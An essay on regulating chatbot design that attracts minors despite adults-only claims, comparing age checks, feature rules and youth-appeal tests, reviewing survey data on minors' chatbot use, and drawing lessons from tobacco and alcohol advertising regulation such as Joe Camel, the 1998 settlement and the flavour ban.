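# Regulating chatbot design that attracts minors despite adults-only claims

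## Adult products that attract minors, and three ways to regulate them

Character.AI is a website and app on which people talk with chatbots that play characters. Users can create their own, and the characters have included video-game heroes and imitations of celebrities such as Elon Musk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) also mentions children's cartoon characters and characters that present themselves as psychologists and doctors. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a survey report for the US advocacy group Common Sense Media, said the company explicitly marketed the service to children as young as 13. After several lawsuits accused the company of endangering children, it announced on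 29 October 2025 that users under 18 would lose "open-ended" chat with the characters (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The change took effect on 25 November. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, describes a separate version for teenagers, with restricted chat features and a two-hour daily limit.

The service's main attraction is now for adults, while some of its characters come from children's cartoons. The company made the change voluntarily, and after it went into bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general warned the court that a buyer could undo it.

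Cigarettes, alcohol and vapes were the first adult products to raise this problem for regulators, because their flavours, packaging or advertising also attracted minors. Chatbots that act as friends, partners or fictional characters raise it again, since a company can set an age limit in its terms of use and still build something that children want.

### The terms

A minor is a person under 18, except in US alcohol and recent tobacco rules, which draw the line at 21.

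A companion chatbot is designed to keep up a human-like relationship with its user over many conversations. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026), which compares new rules in Australia, California and New York, gives Replika, Chai, Nomi and Character.AI as examples. Such products typically express affection, remember personal details and keep the same personality over time, and some offer romantic or sexual conversation. General chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, serve many purposes, but Fraser and colleagues note that people increasingly use them for company. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) counts ChatGPT, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI among the products that offer companion features. Anyone who drafts a law on companion chatbots therefore has to decide what to do about a 15-year-old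 who treats ChatGPT as a friend.

An adults-only claim is a maker's statement that its product is not for minors. It may appear in the terms of use, in an app store rating, on a label or on a sign-up page. Often the maker relies only on self-declaration, where users state their age and nobody checks it. Robb and Mann found that some companion platforms that claim to be for users 18 and over use this method, and they called it ineffective. An age check is any stronger method, such as asking for an identity document or estimating the user's age. Laws often call it age assurance.

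Youth appeal is the power of a product's design or marketing to attract minors, which differs from the number of minors who use the product. Children may use a chatbot heavily because a teacher told them to, and a product that few minors have discovered may have a design that would attract many.

Many general chatbots make no adults-only claim. The most popular ones set a minimum age of 13, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which presents research by Common Sense Media. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17. If that product makes a false age claim, it is that its users are at least 13. The charge of claiming to be adults-only while attracting minors applies to companion apps with an 18+ rule, and now also to the open-ended chat on Character.AI.

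### Three kinds of rule

A government can make the seller check the customer's age. A shop assistant, for example, asks a young-looking customer for an identity card before handing over cigarettes. OpenAI uses a looser check for ChatGPT, estimating whether a user is under 18 from signs such as the kinds of question they type, without verifying their age (ABC News, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, 2026). An outright ban for minors, such as the GUARD Act, a bill in the US Congress that Brookings discusses, which would bar under-18s from companion chatbots, also needs some way of telling who is under 18.

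The government can instead adopt a feature rule, which lets minors use a product but forbids it to do listed things with them. OpenAI has set similar limits voluntarily. ChatGPT for Teens blocks romantic and sexual chat, and OpenAI says it has stopped the chatbot from implying that it is conscious or has feelings for the user. A legislature could make these limits compulsory. Cigarette regulation has no close equivalent, because a cigarette can't work differently for minors. When the US Congress wanted to keep fruit and candy flavours away from minors in 2009, it had to ban them for adults too.

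The remaining option is a youth-appeal test, in which a regulator or industry body judges whether a product's design or marketing attracts minors, regardless of its stated age limit. A cartoon mascot in a cigarette advertisement could fail this test even if every shop checked ID. So could a chatbot that speaks as a children's cartoon character on a service for adults.

Age checks and feature rules both depend on telling minors from adults, so both fail when a 14-year-old passes for 20. A youth-appeal test doesn't require knowing users' ages, but it needs a defensible way to measure appeal, which is hard. It also affects adults, who lose access to any character a regulator removes.

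Fraser and colleagues sort chatbot rules differently, into "locks and blocks" (age gates and content filters), measures against harmful relationship features, and duties that hold companies accountable for managing risk. The relationship measures come close to feature rules, but none of the categories matches a youth-appeal test. They judge Australia's code strong on age gates, content filters and accountability but say it needs more on relationships. OpenAI's own policies, in their view, are strong on relationships but light on accountability. They want all three approaches combined, along with a general duty of care.

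### How many minors use chatbots

US surveys of general chatbot use give fairly similar figures. On 27 October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute reported that 65% of people aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot or companion in their free time, as had 77% of the teenagers, based on a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 67% of 1,204 people of the same ages said yes when interviewers asked "Have you ever used...?" between 18 and 26 March 2026, with ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Claude and Copilot as the examples of chatbots. Pew Research Center (2025) asked 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 whether they ever used an AI chatbot, naming ChatGPT, Copilot and Character.AI as examples, and 64% said they did. That survey ran from 25 September to 9 October 2025. The difference between Pew's 64% and the 77% reported a year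 later may reflect growth in use or only the different wording.

Many children under 13 use chatbots, whatever the terms of use say. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. It reported nearly half for ages 9 to 12 overall, compared with 58% in Common Sense Media's March survey. School use is one likely reason for the difference, since the institute's October figures concern free time and 44% of the young AI users in the March survey said they used AI on a school device.

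NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a much higher figure from a survey by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, in which 90% of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot. According to an earlier preview from the foundation, those students attended 21 schools and districts enrolled in its own programmes, so the figure is a poor guide to the whole country.

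Heavy use by young people is weak evidence that a product appeals to them. Only 11% of the teenagers who used AI told the Youth AI Safety Institute's researchers that they enjoyed it "a lot". The gap between use and enjoyment was wider for AI than for any other screen medium in the survey. When the young people surveyed chose the one platform they could not live without, 4% chose ChatGPT.

### Why the companion figures disagree

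Estimates of the share of minors who use companion chatbots range from under a tenth to almost three quarters. The highest comes from Robb and Mann, who surveyed 1,060 teenagers in April and May 2025. They first defined "AI companions" for respondents as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". The definition named Character.AI and Replika, and added that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count too. They then asked, "How often do you interact with AI companions?"

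Pew's researchers never used the word. They asked teenagers which chatbots they used, and *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports what the same teenagers used chatbots for.

| Survey | Sample | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann, April–May 2025 | 1,060 aged 13–17 | Ever used an "AI companion", ChatGPT in that role included | 72% |
| Robb and Mann, April–May 2025 | same | Uses one for social interaction or relationships | 33% |
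| McClain and colleagues, Sept–Oct 2025 | 1,458 aged 13–17 | Ever used a chatbot for casual conversation | 16% |
| McClain and colleagues, Sept–Oct 2025 | same | Ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Pew Research Center, Sept–Oct 2025 | same | Uses Character.AI | 9% |
| Jed Foundation, Oct 2025–April 2026 | over 5,500 students | Talks to AI for companionship | more than 10% |
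| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 1,032 AI users aged 9–17 | Ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% |

Most of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Pew's 9% covers a single companion product, so it is close to a floor. It also dates from the weeks before Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors. The 72% is more like a ceiling, because it would include a teenager who once tried chatting to ChatGPT about a television show. Press reports have exaggerated it. The ABC News article, an Associated Press story, says that more than 70% of teenagers turn to chatbots for companionship, but Robb and Mann's figures do not support that. Of their respondents, 46% regarded AI companions mainly as a tool or program, and a third used them for any social purpose.

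Robb and Mann found that 12% of their sample used a companion for emotional or mental health support, and McClain and colleagues reported the same figure for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media's figure of 37% is not directly comparable, because it covers only young people who already use AI and includes those who had talked about their feelings only once or twice. About 13% of those users did so every week.

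Chatbots also attract minors by combining schoolwork help and companionship in one product. In NPR's account of the JED survey, nearly two-thirds of students use chatbots for schoolwork and also for either company or comfort when stressed, lonely or anxious. JED's preview of the survey, which counted companionship by itself, put its use at a little over one in ten. Use for emotional help seems to be rising. According to HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026), 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 have turned to a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, compared with 13.1% in a survey a year earlier, though that age range includes young adults.

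Neither Pew nor Robb and Mann gave a separate figure for minors' use of companion chatbots that claim to be adults-only, which is the number a regulator would most want.

### Where chatbots differ from cigarettes

Any smoking harms the smoker, so keeping a 15-year-old from cigarettes takes away nothing of value, and a regulator can treat every feature that attracts minors as a fault. A chatbot, however, may do a minor some good. About half of the teenagers McClain and colleagues surveyed said chatbots had been at least somewhat helpful for schoolwork, and 3% said they had been of little or no help. Among the companion users in Robb and Mann's survey, 39% said they had used in real life a social skill they had practised with the chatbot, most often starting a conversation. These are users' own reports, and nobody tested the skills.

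The case for emotional help is weaker. The Jed Foundation and the research company Surgo Health surveyed more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, and 12% had used generative AI for their mental health. Of those users, 65% said they had turned to it because they had no one they trusted to confide in. The foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* reports that short-term relief was common but did not reliably lead to good experiences over time.

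In the JED student survey, those who used AI while in distress reported worse mental health and more suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that the data cannot show whether the chatbots contributed or whether students already in distress were more likely to seek them out. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest that both happen.

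Brookings treats the harms as established and argues for regulating companion chatbots like a dangerous medical product, with a ban for minors. Fraser and colleagues are harder on the companies but more cautious about judging users. They hold that emotional attachment to a chatbot is not in itself a disorder and that such chatbots often complement human relationships, though they warn that children may be especially impressionable. This disagreement matters for a youth-appeal test because the friendly manner that keeps a lonely 14-year-old talking past midnight may also help a bored one finish an algebra assignment. A regulator who counts only how many minors a chatbot attracts will treat the two cases alike.

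## Cigarettes: advertising limits won through lawsuits, and a flavour ban

From 1987, the R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company advertised Camel cigarettes in the United States with a cartoon camel called Old Joe, later Joe Camel. He had an oversized nose, was often shown socialising, and appeared on billboards, in magazines, and on T-shirts and caps. Shops could not legally sell cigarettes to anyone under 18, and Reynolds maintained that it was advertising to adults who already smoked. Nobody contested the age limit, so the dispute that followed was almost entirely about the campaign's appeal to young people.

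### What researchers measured in 1991

The *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) published three studies of the campaign on 11 December 1991. In one of them, *Brand Logo Recognition by Children Aged 3 to 6 Years* (Fischer, Schwartz and colleagues, 1991), 229 children at ten preschools in Georgia played a card game. Each child received 22 brand logos, one at a time, and placed each on one of 12 pictures of products. A child guessing at random would have got 8.3% right.

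About half the children (51.1%) matched Joe Camel with the cigarette. Nearly the same share matched the Chevrolet logo with the car, while only 18% recognised the plain word "Camel". The share who matched Joe Camel correctly rose from 30.4% among three-year-olds to 91.3% among six-year-olds, who knew him about as well as the Mickey Mouse silhouette of the Disney Channel. A federal official was still using that comparison in 1997. It rests on 23 six-year-olds, 21 of whom matched Joe Camel correctly. Fischer and colleagues acknowledged that they had recruited only children who attended preschool and that their game would be difficult to validate. They still concluded that a cigarette company's "intentions are irrelevant if advertising affects what children know", which is close to a youth-appeal test.

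Children can recognise a logo without liking the product. A later study in the *Journal of Marketing*, *The relationship between cartoon trade character recognition and attitude toward product category* (1995), also covered children aged three to six and found that they recognised Joe Camel. For other products, older children recognised the characters more often and liked the product more, but liking for cigarettes did not rise with age.

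The second JAMA study, by Joseph DiFranza and colleagues, looked at teenagers who already smoked. *Studies Reveal Camel Cigarette Cartoon May Entice Young Children To Smoke* (Flax, 1992) reports the study's finding that less than 0.5% of 3,400 junior and senior high school smokers in seven surveys between 1976 and 1988 smoked Camels, while 32.8% of the smokers in a survey of students in five states during the 1990–91 school year preferred them. DiFranza and colleagues estimated that minors' yearly spending on Camels had risen from $6 million to $476 million. They also found that children were more likely than adults to recognise the cartoon and to think Joe "cool". The third study found that very young teenagers recognised Camel advertisements more often than older teenagers and adults did.

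Thomas Lauria of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, told Flax that recognising an advertisement "does not necessarily equate to consumption". Reynolds disputed the market-share figure. The Los Angeles Times' *'Joe Camel' Ads Illegally Target Youths, FTC Says* reported the company's 1997 claim that only 3.1% of teenage smokers chose Camels. *Camel History*, by the advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, reports that Reynolds's internal documents put the brand's share of smokers aged 14 to 17 at 2.4% in 1979 and its share of the teenage market at 13.3% in 1993. If those figures are right, DiFranza's data from five states overstated the rise, and the company's public figure was less than a quarter of its internal one from four years earlier.

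Even an agreed market share would not have shown whether the cartoon led teenagers to start smoking, because Camel could have gained teenagers who would otherwise have started on Marlboro. The industry said that its advertising only persuaded adult smokers to switch brands. Fischer and colleagues replied that about 10% of smokers switched in a given year, too few to justify the $3.27 billion that the companies spent on advertising and promotion in 1988. That is a good argument against the industry's account, but it doesn't show that the cartoon led anyone to start smoking.

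John Pierce came closest to showing that the Joe Camel campaign led adolescents to smoke. *Addicted to Nicotine* links the campaign's launch to the end of a 12-year decline in adolescent smoking. The timing fits, but Reynolds also released a redesigned Camel, aimed at younger men, alongside the cartoon. Over the next five years the company kept making the cigarette smoother, which would also have made it easier for beginners to smoke.

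### The federal complaint and the end of the campaign

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair business practices, investigated the campaign twice and closed the first inquiry in 1994 without action. Three commissioners wrote that the case depended on whether the campaign had increased smoking among children, and that "the evidence to support that intuition is not there".

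Members of Congress petitioned the FTC to reconsider, and on 28 May 1997 it issued a complaint by three votes to two. The FTC alleged that the campaign was an unfair practice because it caused serious injury that children were too young to reasonably avoid, since they could not grasp the long-term risks, and because no benefit outweighed that injury. On its theory, the FTC did not need to allege that Reynolds wanted child customers, only that the company knew or should have known that the cartoon would appeal substantially to people under 18. It still had to show that this appeal led to smoking. Azcuenaga (1997), in *Statement of Commissioner Mary L. Azcuenaga*, dissented on that ground. She thought the new evidence was no stronger than what the agency had rejected in 1994, but said she could still find against Reynolds if the trial produced better evidence.

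Old company memos suggest that Reynolds wanted to attract young smokers, at least in the 1970s. The *Mangini report*, from a separate lawsuit over Joe Camel, quotes a 1973 paper by the Reynolds researcher Claude Teague: "over the long term we must get our share of the youth market".

Reynolds replaced the campaign in 1997, while the case was pending. The FTC welcomed the decision but still wanted an enforceable order against bringing the camel back. The trial opened on 9 November 1998, and two weeks later Reynolds and the other big cigarette makers settled with the states on terms that included a ban on cartoons. The commissioners dropped the case in the FTC's *Order Dismissing Complaint* (1999) because the settlement had delivered most of what they wanted. They did not decide whether Joe Camel had caused children to smoke.

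Reynolds had argued that the government needed a definitive, statistically significant study to link the advertisements to smoking. The judge was not convinced, and the commissioners agreed with him in the order that other evidence might be enough. They declined to say what kind, so the next agency to bring such a case would have no precedent on what evidence is enough.

Researchers whose work was useful to the government also risked having to hand over their data. Reynolds subpoenaed the unpublished data behind Pierce's 1998 JAMA study of cigarette promotion. After the dismissal, it asked to keep them, arguing that it might need them for another six years. Pierce feared the company would use them to discredit his work. The FTC's *Order With Respect to Protective Order* (1999) required Reynolds to return them.

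### What the companies signed in 1998

On 23 November 1998, Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard reached the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas had settled separately. More than 45 tobacco companies eventually joined the agreement, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *The Master Settlement Agreement*. The states had sued mainly to recover the cost of treating smokers, and the companies agreed to pay an estimated $206 billion over 25 years, as ABC News' *Study: Tobacco Firms Still Target Youths* reported in 2001. The companies also agreed to limits on their advertising.

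The cartoon ban covers advertising, promotion, packaging and labels. A drawing counts as a cartoon if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it has comically exaggerated features;
- it gives human characteristics to an animal, a plant or an object;
- it gives its subject unnatural powers, such as X-ray vision.

The definition names Joe Camel, and it exempts any drawing already in a company's corporate logo or on its packs on 1 July 1998. Nobody has to show that a child liked the drawing, or even saw it, so the ban is easy to apply but also easy to design around. The Marlboro cowboy, for instance, is a human figure with no superhuman abilities, and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement* lists him among the things that the companies could keep.

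A broader clause forbids the companies to "take any action, directly or indirectly, to target Youth" in marketing, with youth defined as anyone under 18. It also forbids any action whose primary purpose is to start, maintain or increase smoking by minors. Other clauses ended tobacco advertising on billboards and public transport, and limited sponsorship of sports and concerts.

Each state's court entered a consent decree, a binding order that both sides accept, so an attorney general who suspects a breach can ask that court for an injunction or a financial penalty. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Enforcing the MSA* lists grounds for such cases, including cartoons, branded merchandise, free cigarettes given out without an age check, and advertisements in magazines with many young readers.

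The companies also waived their right to challenge these limits as unconstitutional. This helped the states because a legislature that imposed the same rules would have had to defend them in court, and in *Lorillard v. Reilly* (2001) the Supreme Court struck down some of Massachusetts's own limits on tobacco advertising.

### Magazines after the settlement

The agreement set no specific limits on magazine advertisements. In *The Master Settlement Agreement with the Tobacco Industry and Cigarette Advertising in Magazines*, Charles King and Michael Siegel (2001) tracked magazine advertising for 15 cigarette brands from 1995 to 2000. King told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in 2002 that two years after the settlement, 11 of the 15 brands still reached more than two-thirds of all young people. Marlboro, Newport and Camel, the brands most popular with the young,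 reached a larger share than the other 12 on average.

Siegel told ABC News that the findings were strong evidence that companies were targeting children. The spending figures are weaker evidence of this than the reach figures. Spending on youth brands in youth-oriented magazines rose almost 6%, from $56.4 million in 1995 to $59.6 million in 2000, but US consumer prices rose about 13%, so spending fell after inflation. The companies were still reaching most minors, which is what mattered under a clause about targeting.

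UChicago Medicine's *Cigarette ads target youth, violating $250 billion 1998 settlement* (2002) presents the work of University of Chicago researchers, who found that the three major companies had all selectively increased their youth targeting since 1998. They proposed banning cigarette advertisements in every magazine.

### How a California court inferred targeting

California's attorney general sued Reynolds on 19 March 2001 over its magazine advertisements. Reynolds said it was targeting smokers aged 21 to 34. According to the San Diego Superior Court's *Statement of Decision* (2002), the company did not change its magazine policy after signing the settlement until June 2000, and avoided only magazines in which most readers were under 21. In December 1999 its general counsel told the attorneys general that Reynolds would not accept any readership limit below 50%, although minors aged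 12 to 17 were about 10.7% of the population.

Reynolds's competitors limited their magazine advertising first. In January 2000 Brown & Williamson stopped advertising in magazines where minors made up more than 15% of readers. Philip Morris adopted a similar limit in May and added a cap of two million young readers. Reynolds then set its limit at one-third, which excluded only one magazine it had been using, *Vibe*. On the day California sued, Reynolds lowered the limit to 25% and dropped *Spin*.

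The figures came from Mediamark Research (MRI), a survey company whose data Reynolds used to plan its own campaigns. MRI asks people whether they have recently read or looked into a given magazine. Planners use the answers to calculate an advertising schedule's reach (the percentage of a group with at least one chance to see an advertisement during the year) and its frequency (how many chances they had on average).

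| Reynolds advertising | Minors aged 12–17 | Smokers aged 21–34 |
|---|---|---|
| All brands, 1999 | 97.1%, 68.2 times | 97.9%, 62.7 times |
| Camel only, 1999 | 88.5%, 22.7 times | 88%, 16.8 times |
| All brands, 2000 | 95.2%, 54.7 times | 96.3%, 54.2 times |

The trial judge ruled that Reynolds had "indirectly" targeted minors, whatever it intended, because its advertisements reached them to virtually the same degree as its stated target. He fined the company $20 million. On appeal, McDonald (2004), writing for the court in *People Ex Rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co*, rejected that reading but upheld the finding. McDonald wrote that "target" implies intent, so the state had to prove it. But in tort law a person intends both what he desires and what he knows is substantially certain to follow from his conduct. Reynolds could calculate from its data that its advertisements were reaching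 minors about as often as young adult smokers, and it could have chosen other magazines without losing much of its adult audience. The court therefore deemed it to have targeted both groups.

Reynolds argued that minors had seen the advertisements only incidentally. It had also pledged to do no tracking research on people under 18, and every marketing employee signed the pledge in 1998. Reynolds presented this as restraint, but it meant that nobody in marketing had to look at how many minors the advertisements reached. The trial judge found that the company had "studiously avoided" the comparison, probably because it knew the answer, and the appeal court relied on that finding. A chatbot company that depends on self-declaration and never estimates its users' ages is in a similar position. However, a court could hold it to the same standard only if someone outside the company had measured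 the audience, as MRI had.

MRI counts chances to see an advertisement rather than people who saw one, and only 23% of the teenagers who received its survey replied, so it had to weight and adjust the answers. Reynolds attacked the data on these grounds, but the courts accepted the data, partly because the advertising industry relied on the same figures.

The appeal court sent the fine back for reconsideration, and the two sides settled. Under the San Diego Superior Court's *Order Approving Settlement and Dismissing Claims* (2004), Reynolds paid $17.25 million, of which about $11.4 million was the penalty and the rest legal costs. Six years after the companies had signed a promise not to target minors, Reynolds also accepted numerical limits on its advertising. It could not advertise cigarettes in a magazine with more than 15% young readers, unless the advertisement went only into copies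 for subscribers aged 25 or over. For each brand, total exposure among minors, adjusted for group size, could not exceed 70% of exposure among smokers aged 21 to 34.

### Partial bans and complete ones

The 1998 agreement still allowed cigarette advertising in magazines and inside shops, among other outlets. According to HispanicAd's *Federal Trade Commission Cigarette Report For 1999* (2001), the five largest manufacturers spent $8.24 billion on advertising and promotion in 1999, the first year under the agreement. That was 22.3% more than the year before. Cigarette sales fell over the same period.

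Economists explained this by arguing that when a government closes some advertising channels, companies shift their spending to the others. A partial ban may therefore change where people see cigarette advertising without much reducing how much they see. Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka tested this in *The Effect of Tobacco Advertising Bans on Tobacco Consumption* (2000), using data from 22 mostly wealthy countries between 1970 and 1992. They estimated that a comprehensive set of bans reduces tobacco consumption by about 6%, while a limited set has little or no effect.

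The 6% figure covers consumption by people of all ages, so the effect on minors may be larger or smaller. Countries that ban all tobacco advertising also tend to take other measures against smoking, and a comparison of countries can only partly adjust for these. Still, the result is consistent with what happened in American magazines, and is a reason to doubt that the cartoon ban did much by itself.

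### Why youth smoking fell

After the settlement, smoking among US secondary school students fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002. The agreement also led to two other changes alongside the marketing limits.

Price was one factor. When the companies signed the settlement, they raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack to cover their payments to the states. Teenagers have little money and respond strongly to price. Chaloupka and Michael Grossman (1996), in *Price, Tobacco Control Policies and Youth Smoking*, estimated from school surveys in the early 1990s that a 10% price rise cuts the share of young people who smoke by nearly 7%.

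The other was advertising against smoking. Truth Initiative's *Master Settlement Agreement* traces the organisation's origin to the settlement, which called for an independent body to prevent youth tobacco use. Its "truth" campaign began in 2000 and was separate from the cigarette companies' own youth-prevention advertisements. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues (2005) used yearly surveys of about 50,000 students to compare television markets where the campaign ran heavily with those where it ran lightly. They attributed about 22% of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002 to the campaign, or roughly 1.6 of the 7.3 percentage points.

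The effect of the marketing limits is harder to measure. Researchers could estimate the effects of price and of the "truth" advertisements because cigarette prices differ from state to state and the advertisements ran more heavily in some cities than in others. But Joe Camel and the tobacco billboards disappeared everywhere within a couple of years, and the four states outside the agreement make poor controls because they had their own settlements with the industry. There was therefore no natural experiment (a comparison of places or periods with and without a rule that researchers did not assign) that could isolate the effect of the cartoon ban. Given the size of the price effect, the agreement may well have reduced teenage smoking more by making cigarettes expensive than by restricting their advertising.

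### The 2009 flavour ban

A 2009 federal law gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco and, from that September, banned cigarettes with fruit, candy and similar flavours. It exempted menthol, and flavoured cigars and pipe tobacco also stayed on sale. The ban removed an attractive feature from the product itself. National surveys had already been recording what teenagers smoked for years.

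Courtemanche, Palmer and Pesko (2017), in *Influence of the Flavored Cigarette Ban on Adolescent Tobacco Use*, analysed surveys of 197,834 middle and high school students from 1999 to 2013. After the ban, students were 17% less likely to smoke cigarettes. But the study also found substitution, meaning that users moved to similar products the ban did not cover. Among smokers, use of menthol cigarettes was 45% higher, cigars 34% higher and pipes 55% higher. The probability of using any tobacco product fell by only 6%. These are relative changes, so a 6% fall would take a rate of 20% to just under 19%.

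A second group, at George Mason University, reported much larger effects using a different national survey that ran from 2002 to 2017. The Partnership to End Addiction's *Ban of Flavored Cigarettes Resulted in Large Drop in Teen Smoking* reports a 43% drop in smoking at ages 12 to 17 and a 27% drop at ages 18 to 25, with no similar drop among older adults. Young people again turned to menthol, however. Comparing age groups improves on a simple before-and-after study, because anything that discouraged all smokers equally would also have reduced smoking among older adults.

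Comparing young people with older adults can't separate the flavour ban's effect from other changes that affected the young more. In April 2009, five months before the ban, the federal tax on cigarettes rose from 39 cents to $1.01 a pack, and teenagers are more sensitive to price than their parents. The 2009 law also banned tobacco brands from sponsoring sports and entertainment, which might have mattered more to the young. By 2017, many teenagers who might once have smoked were using vapes, so researchers who study a longer period may attribute more of that shift to the flavour ban. Courtemanche and colleagues' estimates are safer because they stop in 2013, though they too lack an unaffected group of states for comparison because the ban was national.

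### Taking away an attractive feature

Banning flavoured cigarettes probably reduced smoking among minors, but exemptions for similar products shrank the gain. In 2010, a teenager who wanted a sweet smoke could still buy a flavoured cigar, and one who disliked the harshness of plain tobacco could buy menthols. If the ban had covered those products too, the overall fall might have been nearer 17% than 6%, but this can't be determined from the survey, since some of these smokers might have gone back to plain cigarettes.

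Joe Camel's retirement is a poorer guide, partly because prices rose a year later. Reynolds also kept the brand, the budget and the aim of attracting young adults when it dropped the cartoon. It replaced the camel with another campaign, and in 2000 it placed 89% of its Camel advertisements in magazines whose readership had a higher share of minors than the population. A company that loses one attractive feature can look for another that a rule against listed features does not cover. The general ban on targeting minors did cover Reynolds's magazine advertising, but enforcing it took a lawsuit of nearly four years.

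Chatbot makers and their users could get around restrictions in the same two ways. A company that had to withdraw its cartoon characters could write new ones with the same manner, in far less time than it takes to redesign a cigarette. A 14-year-old who lost a favourite character on one app could ask a general chatbot to play it.

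## Alcohol: codes that the industry enforces on itself

Reynolds accepted numerical limits on its cigarette advertising only after California sued it, whereas American alcohol companies wrote their own limits. Three trade associations, the Beer Institute, the Wine Institute and the Distilled Spirits Council of the United States (DISCUS), each have a voluntary code restricting the content and placement of members' advertisements, and a review board that hears complaints. The codes treat people under 21 as minors.

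### Content that "primarily" appeals to minors

DISCUS's *Code of Responsible Practices for Beverage Alcohol Advertising and Marketing* (2025) prohibits advertising, packaging and labels that appeal primarily to people under 21. Material breaks the rule if it has a "special attractiveness" to them beyond its general attractiveness to adults. Examples include Santa Claus, the Easter Bunny and cartoon characters, when these appeal primarily to minors. Models and actors must be at least 25.

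This test compares an advertisement's appeal to minors with its appeal to adults. An advertisement that 60% of teenagers and 60% of adults enjoy would pass, while one that 20% of teenagers and 5% of adults enjoy would fail, even though the first attracts three times as many teenagers. Joe Camel would probably have failed, because children were more likely than adults to think he was "cool".

In its 1999 report *Self-Regulation in the Alcohol Industry*, the FTC advised companies to prohibit advertisements with substantial underage appeal even if adults liked them too. The spirits and beer associations' codes still prohibit only advertisements that appeal "primarily" to minors. Noel, Babor and Robaina (2017) argue in *Industry self-regulation of alcohol marketing* that this word gives companies a ready justification for content that attracts young people without being too obvious about it.

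DISCUS's review board consists of at least five of the association's own directors or their designees. Frankfurt Kurnit's *DISCUS Gives Emodka Vodka a Thumbs Down* reports that the board ruled against a French vodka that came in a yellow ball decorated like an emoji. The same law firm's *Are Candy Canes for Kids?* reports that the board could not reach a majority on a competitor's complaint about small bottles of Fireball whisky inside large plastic candy canes. The complaint procedure doesn't call for any survey of minors, so members have to decide by argument whether packaging such as a candy cane is for children.

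### The cap on minors in the audience

The codes also require advertisers to place an advertisement only where they can reasonably expect at least 73.8% of the audience to be 21 or over, so up to 26.2% may be under 21. The required share was 50% until the industry raised it to 70% from 2004, and then to 71.6% in 2011. DISCUS's *Distillers Adopt 73.8% 21+ Demographic Placement Standard* bases the latest change on the 2020 census. The figure is the share of the US population aged 21 or over, so the last two increases came from an ageing population.

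With a large audience, the numbers get big quickly. A television programme with 10 million viewers can include 2.62 million minors and still comply.

An advertisement can also comply while reaching a larger share of minors than of adults, because DISCUS counts magazine readers from age 12 but bases its cap on a population that includes babies. Noel and colleagues put minors at about 15% of Americans aged 12 and over. At that rate, a town with 100,000 people in that age range would have 15,000 minors and 85,000 adults. A magazine with 10,000 readers there, exactly at the 26.2% cap, would have 2,620 minors and 7,380 adults among its readers. It would reach 17.5% of the town's minors and 8.7% of its adults, so a minor would be about twice as likely as an adult to see the advertisement.

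For television and websites, the count starts at age 2, which brings the cap much closer to the real share of minors. But the count treats a four-year-old and a 17-year-old alike, so if a programme has almost no viewers under 12, teenagers can make up the whole 26.2%, and the magazine calculation applies again. Where a magazine has no data on readers aged 12 to 17, DISCUS lets advertisers use figures for readers aged 18 and over, which leave out most teenagers.

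Noel and colleagues recommend capping minors' share of the audience at about 15% where the data start at age 12, and about 5% where they start at 18. *Striking a Balance*, a report by the Center on Alcohol Marketing and Youth, describes how companies could move their advertising to meet a 15% cap.

### What the FTC found, 1999 to 2014

The FTC doesn't write the codes, but it can order companies to hand over data on their advertising. It has published four reviews.

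| Report | Adult share required | Placements that met it | Adults in the total audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 50% | "poor compliance" | not given |
| 2003 | 50% | 99% | not given |
| 2008 (advertisements from early 2005) | 70% | 92.5% | over 85% |
| 2014 (advertisements from early 2011) | 70% | 93.1% | 85.4% |

Compliance with the industry's codes improved quickly after the FTC criticised it. But the FTC noted in 2003 that the 50% standard had let advertisements for sweet malt drinks reach a substantial youth audience. Teenage drinking kept falling while companies marketed those drinks aggressively, so the factors reducing it outweighed any effect of the advertisements.

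The FTC's *Self-Regulation in the Alcohol Industry* (2014) reports that alcohol advertisements on ordinary websites made about 11.5 billion impressions in the first half of 2011, where one impression is one person seeing one advertisement once. Minors accounted for 15.5% of them, or about 1.8 billion. Placements that missed the 70% standard produced 1.3% of all impressions, about 150 million. Even if minors had seen every one of those, compliant advertisements would still have reached them more than 1.6 billion times.

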